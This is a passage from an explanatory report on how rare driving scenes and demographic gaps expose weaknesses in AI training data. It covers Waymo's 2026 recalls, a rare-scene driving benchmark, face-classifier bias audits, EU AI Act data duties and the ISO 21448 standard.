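### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved situations that are familiar to human drivers but uncommon on any one trip. On 20 April, an empty car approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove on.

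Waymo hadn't yet developed a permanent fix when it filed the report. In the meantime, it kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A company can sometimes make a dangerous combination less likely this way before it corrects the software.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones six times around Phoenix in April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault. The second could come from a lack of training examples, but also from poor visibility or an outdated map.

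Five of the Phoenix entries are from one day, as are all seven from the Bay Area. Cars with the same software can fail at the same site in quick succession, so 13 entries may represent only a few different combinations.

Waymo began installing a software update on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). But AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports another 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the US. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November.

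Waymo issued another recall at the same time because of a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

The difficult combination was a hand signal followed by a blocked view. The car had responded correctly while the officer was visible, so a test with single pictures of police officers could easily have missed the problem. The software in the Tempe crash also discarded earlier information, in that case the woman's past positions. A feature map for such cases would need features that describe a sequence of events, such as how long an officer is out of view.

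In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board has not yet determined the cause, so it is too early to count the crash as evidence of a data gap.

### Searching fleet data for rare scenes

Driving companies look for unusual scenes in their cars' recordings. Operators of Uber's test cars could use a tablet to tag an event outside, such as a stopped school bus, or an unexpected reaction by the car. Waymo discovered the first known school-bus failure of the kind covered by the 2025 recall by monitoring its cars in service. Its engineers then found the fault while investigating an increase in such events. These methods can reveal a rare combination only after a car has encountered it.

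A larger fleet encounters rare combinations more often. A fleet that drives two million miles a week encounters a situation that arises once in ten million miles about ten times a year. The towed-pickup recall covered 444 vehicles, while each of the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488. If each car drives about as far as before and in similar places, the fleet should now encounter such a pickup about ten times as often. A developer who estimates how often each cell of a feature map comes up in use therefore has to update the estimate as the service grows.

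Waymo has also published a collection of rare scenes for other researchers. It contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations such as construction zones and debris on the road. In *WOD-E2E*, which describes the collection, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that such situations occur with a frequency below 0.03%. If this is a share of driving time, recording 12 hours of them would take at least 40,000 hours of driving.

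A model receives the camera images and plans the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored several possible paths for each test scene on a scale of 0 to 10. A plan close to one of these paths gets that path's score, and a plan farther away gets a lower one. This is fairer than measuring the plan's distance from the path the car actually took, because there is often more than one safe way to pass an obstacle.

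The model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge scored 7.99 on the test scenes. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), who built it, report in *Poutine* that an earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of scenes, where the path the car had driven scored 8.13. The model can evidently plan well in many rare scenes. But it was trained on about 11 hours of recordings from the same collection, so the scores don't show how it would handle combinations missing from its training data. Because the scenes are recordings, the scores also don't show what would happen if a car followed the plan and other drivers reacted.

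### Skin tone and gender in face classifiers

Outside researchers can test a commercial image classifier without seeing its training data, by sending it photographs whose features they know. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades* with three services that labelled faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by gender and skin tone. The error rates were as follows:

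| Service | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women was much higher than the separate effects of gender and skin tone would suggest. Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women, and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men, than for lighter-skinned men. If these effects added up, its error rate for darker-skinned women would have been 7.7%, but it was 20.8%. The same calculation gives 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM. An audit that reported results only by gender, or only by skin tone, would have understated the problem.

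A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is a plausible cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not check it. They did find that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two public collections used to test face software, so a service could do well on those collections and still perform badly for darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Kairos and Amazon, which were not in the first audit, had higher error rates of 22.5% and 31.4%, respectively.

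These results show that developers could greatly reduce the errors, so darker-skinned women's faces were not inherently too hard to classify. The results don't show whether new training data or another change reduced the errors. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, and the companies knew what the first had tested, so the improvement may be smaller on other photographs.

### Legal duties and safety standards

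Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify gaps or shortcomings in their data that prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the setting in which people will use the system. The Act doesn't prescribe a method for finding these gaps, such as counting pairs of features.

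The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars, which come under separate EU vehicle rules. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

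For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm can't handle a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Under the standard, developers should make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they have evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. On a feature map, dark cells are known hazards, and white and grey cells may contain unknown ones.

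The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it doesn't give outsiders access to a company's training data. The AI Act does entitle national supervisory authorities to see the training data of the systems that Article 10 covers. After a failure, an authority could count the examples of the combination in the data, which the public records of the Tempe and Phoenix collisions don't allow.
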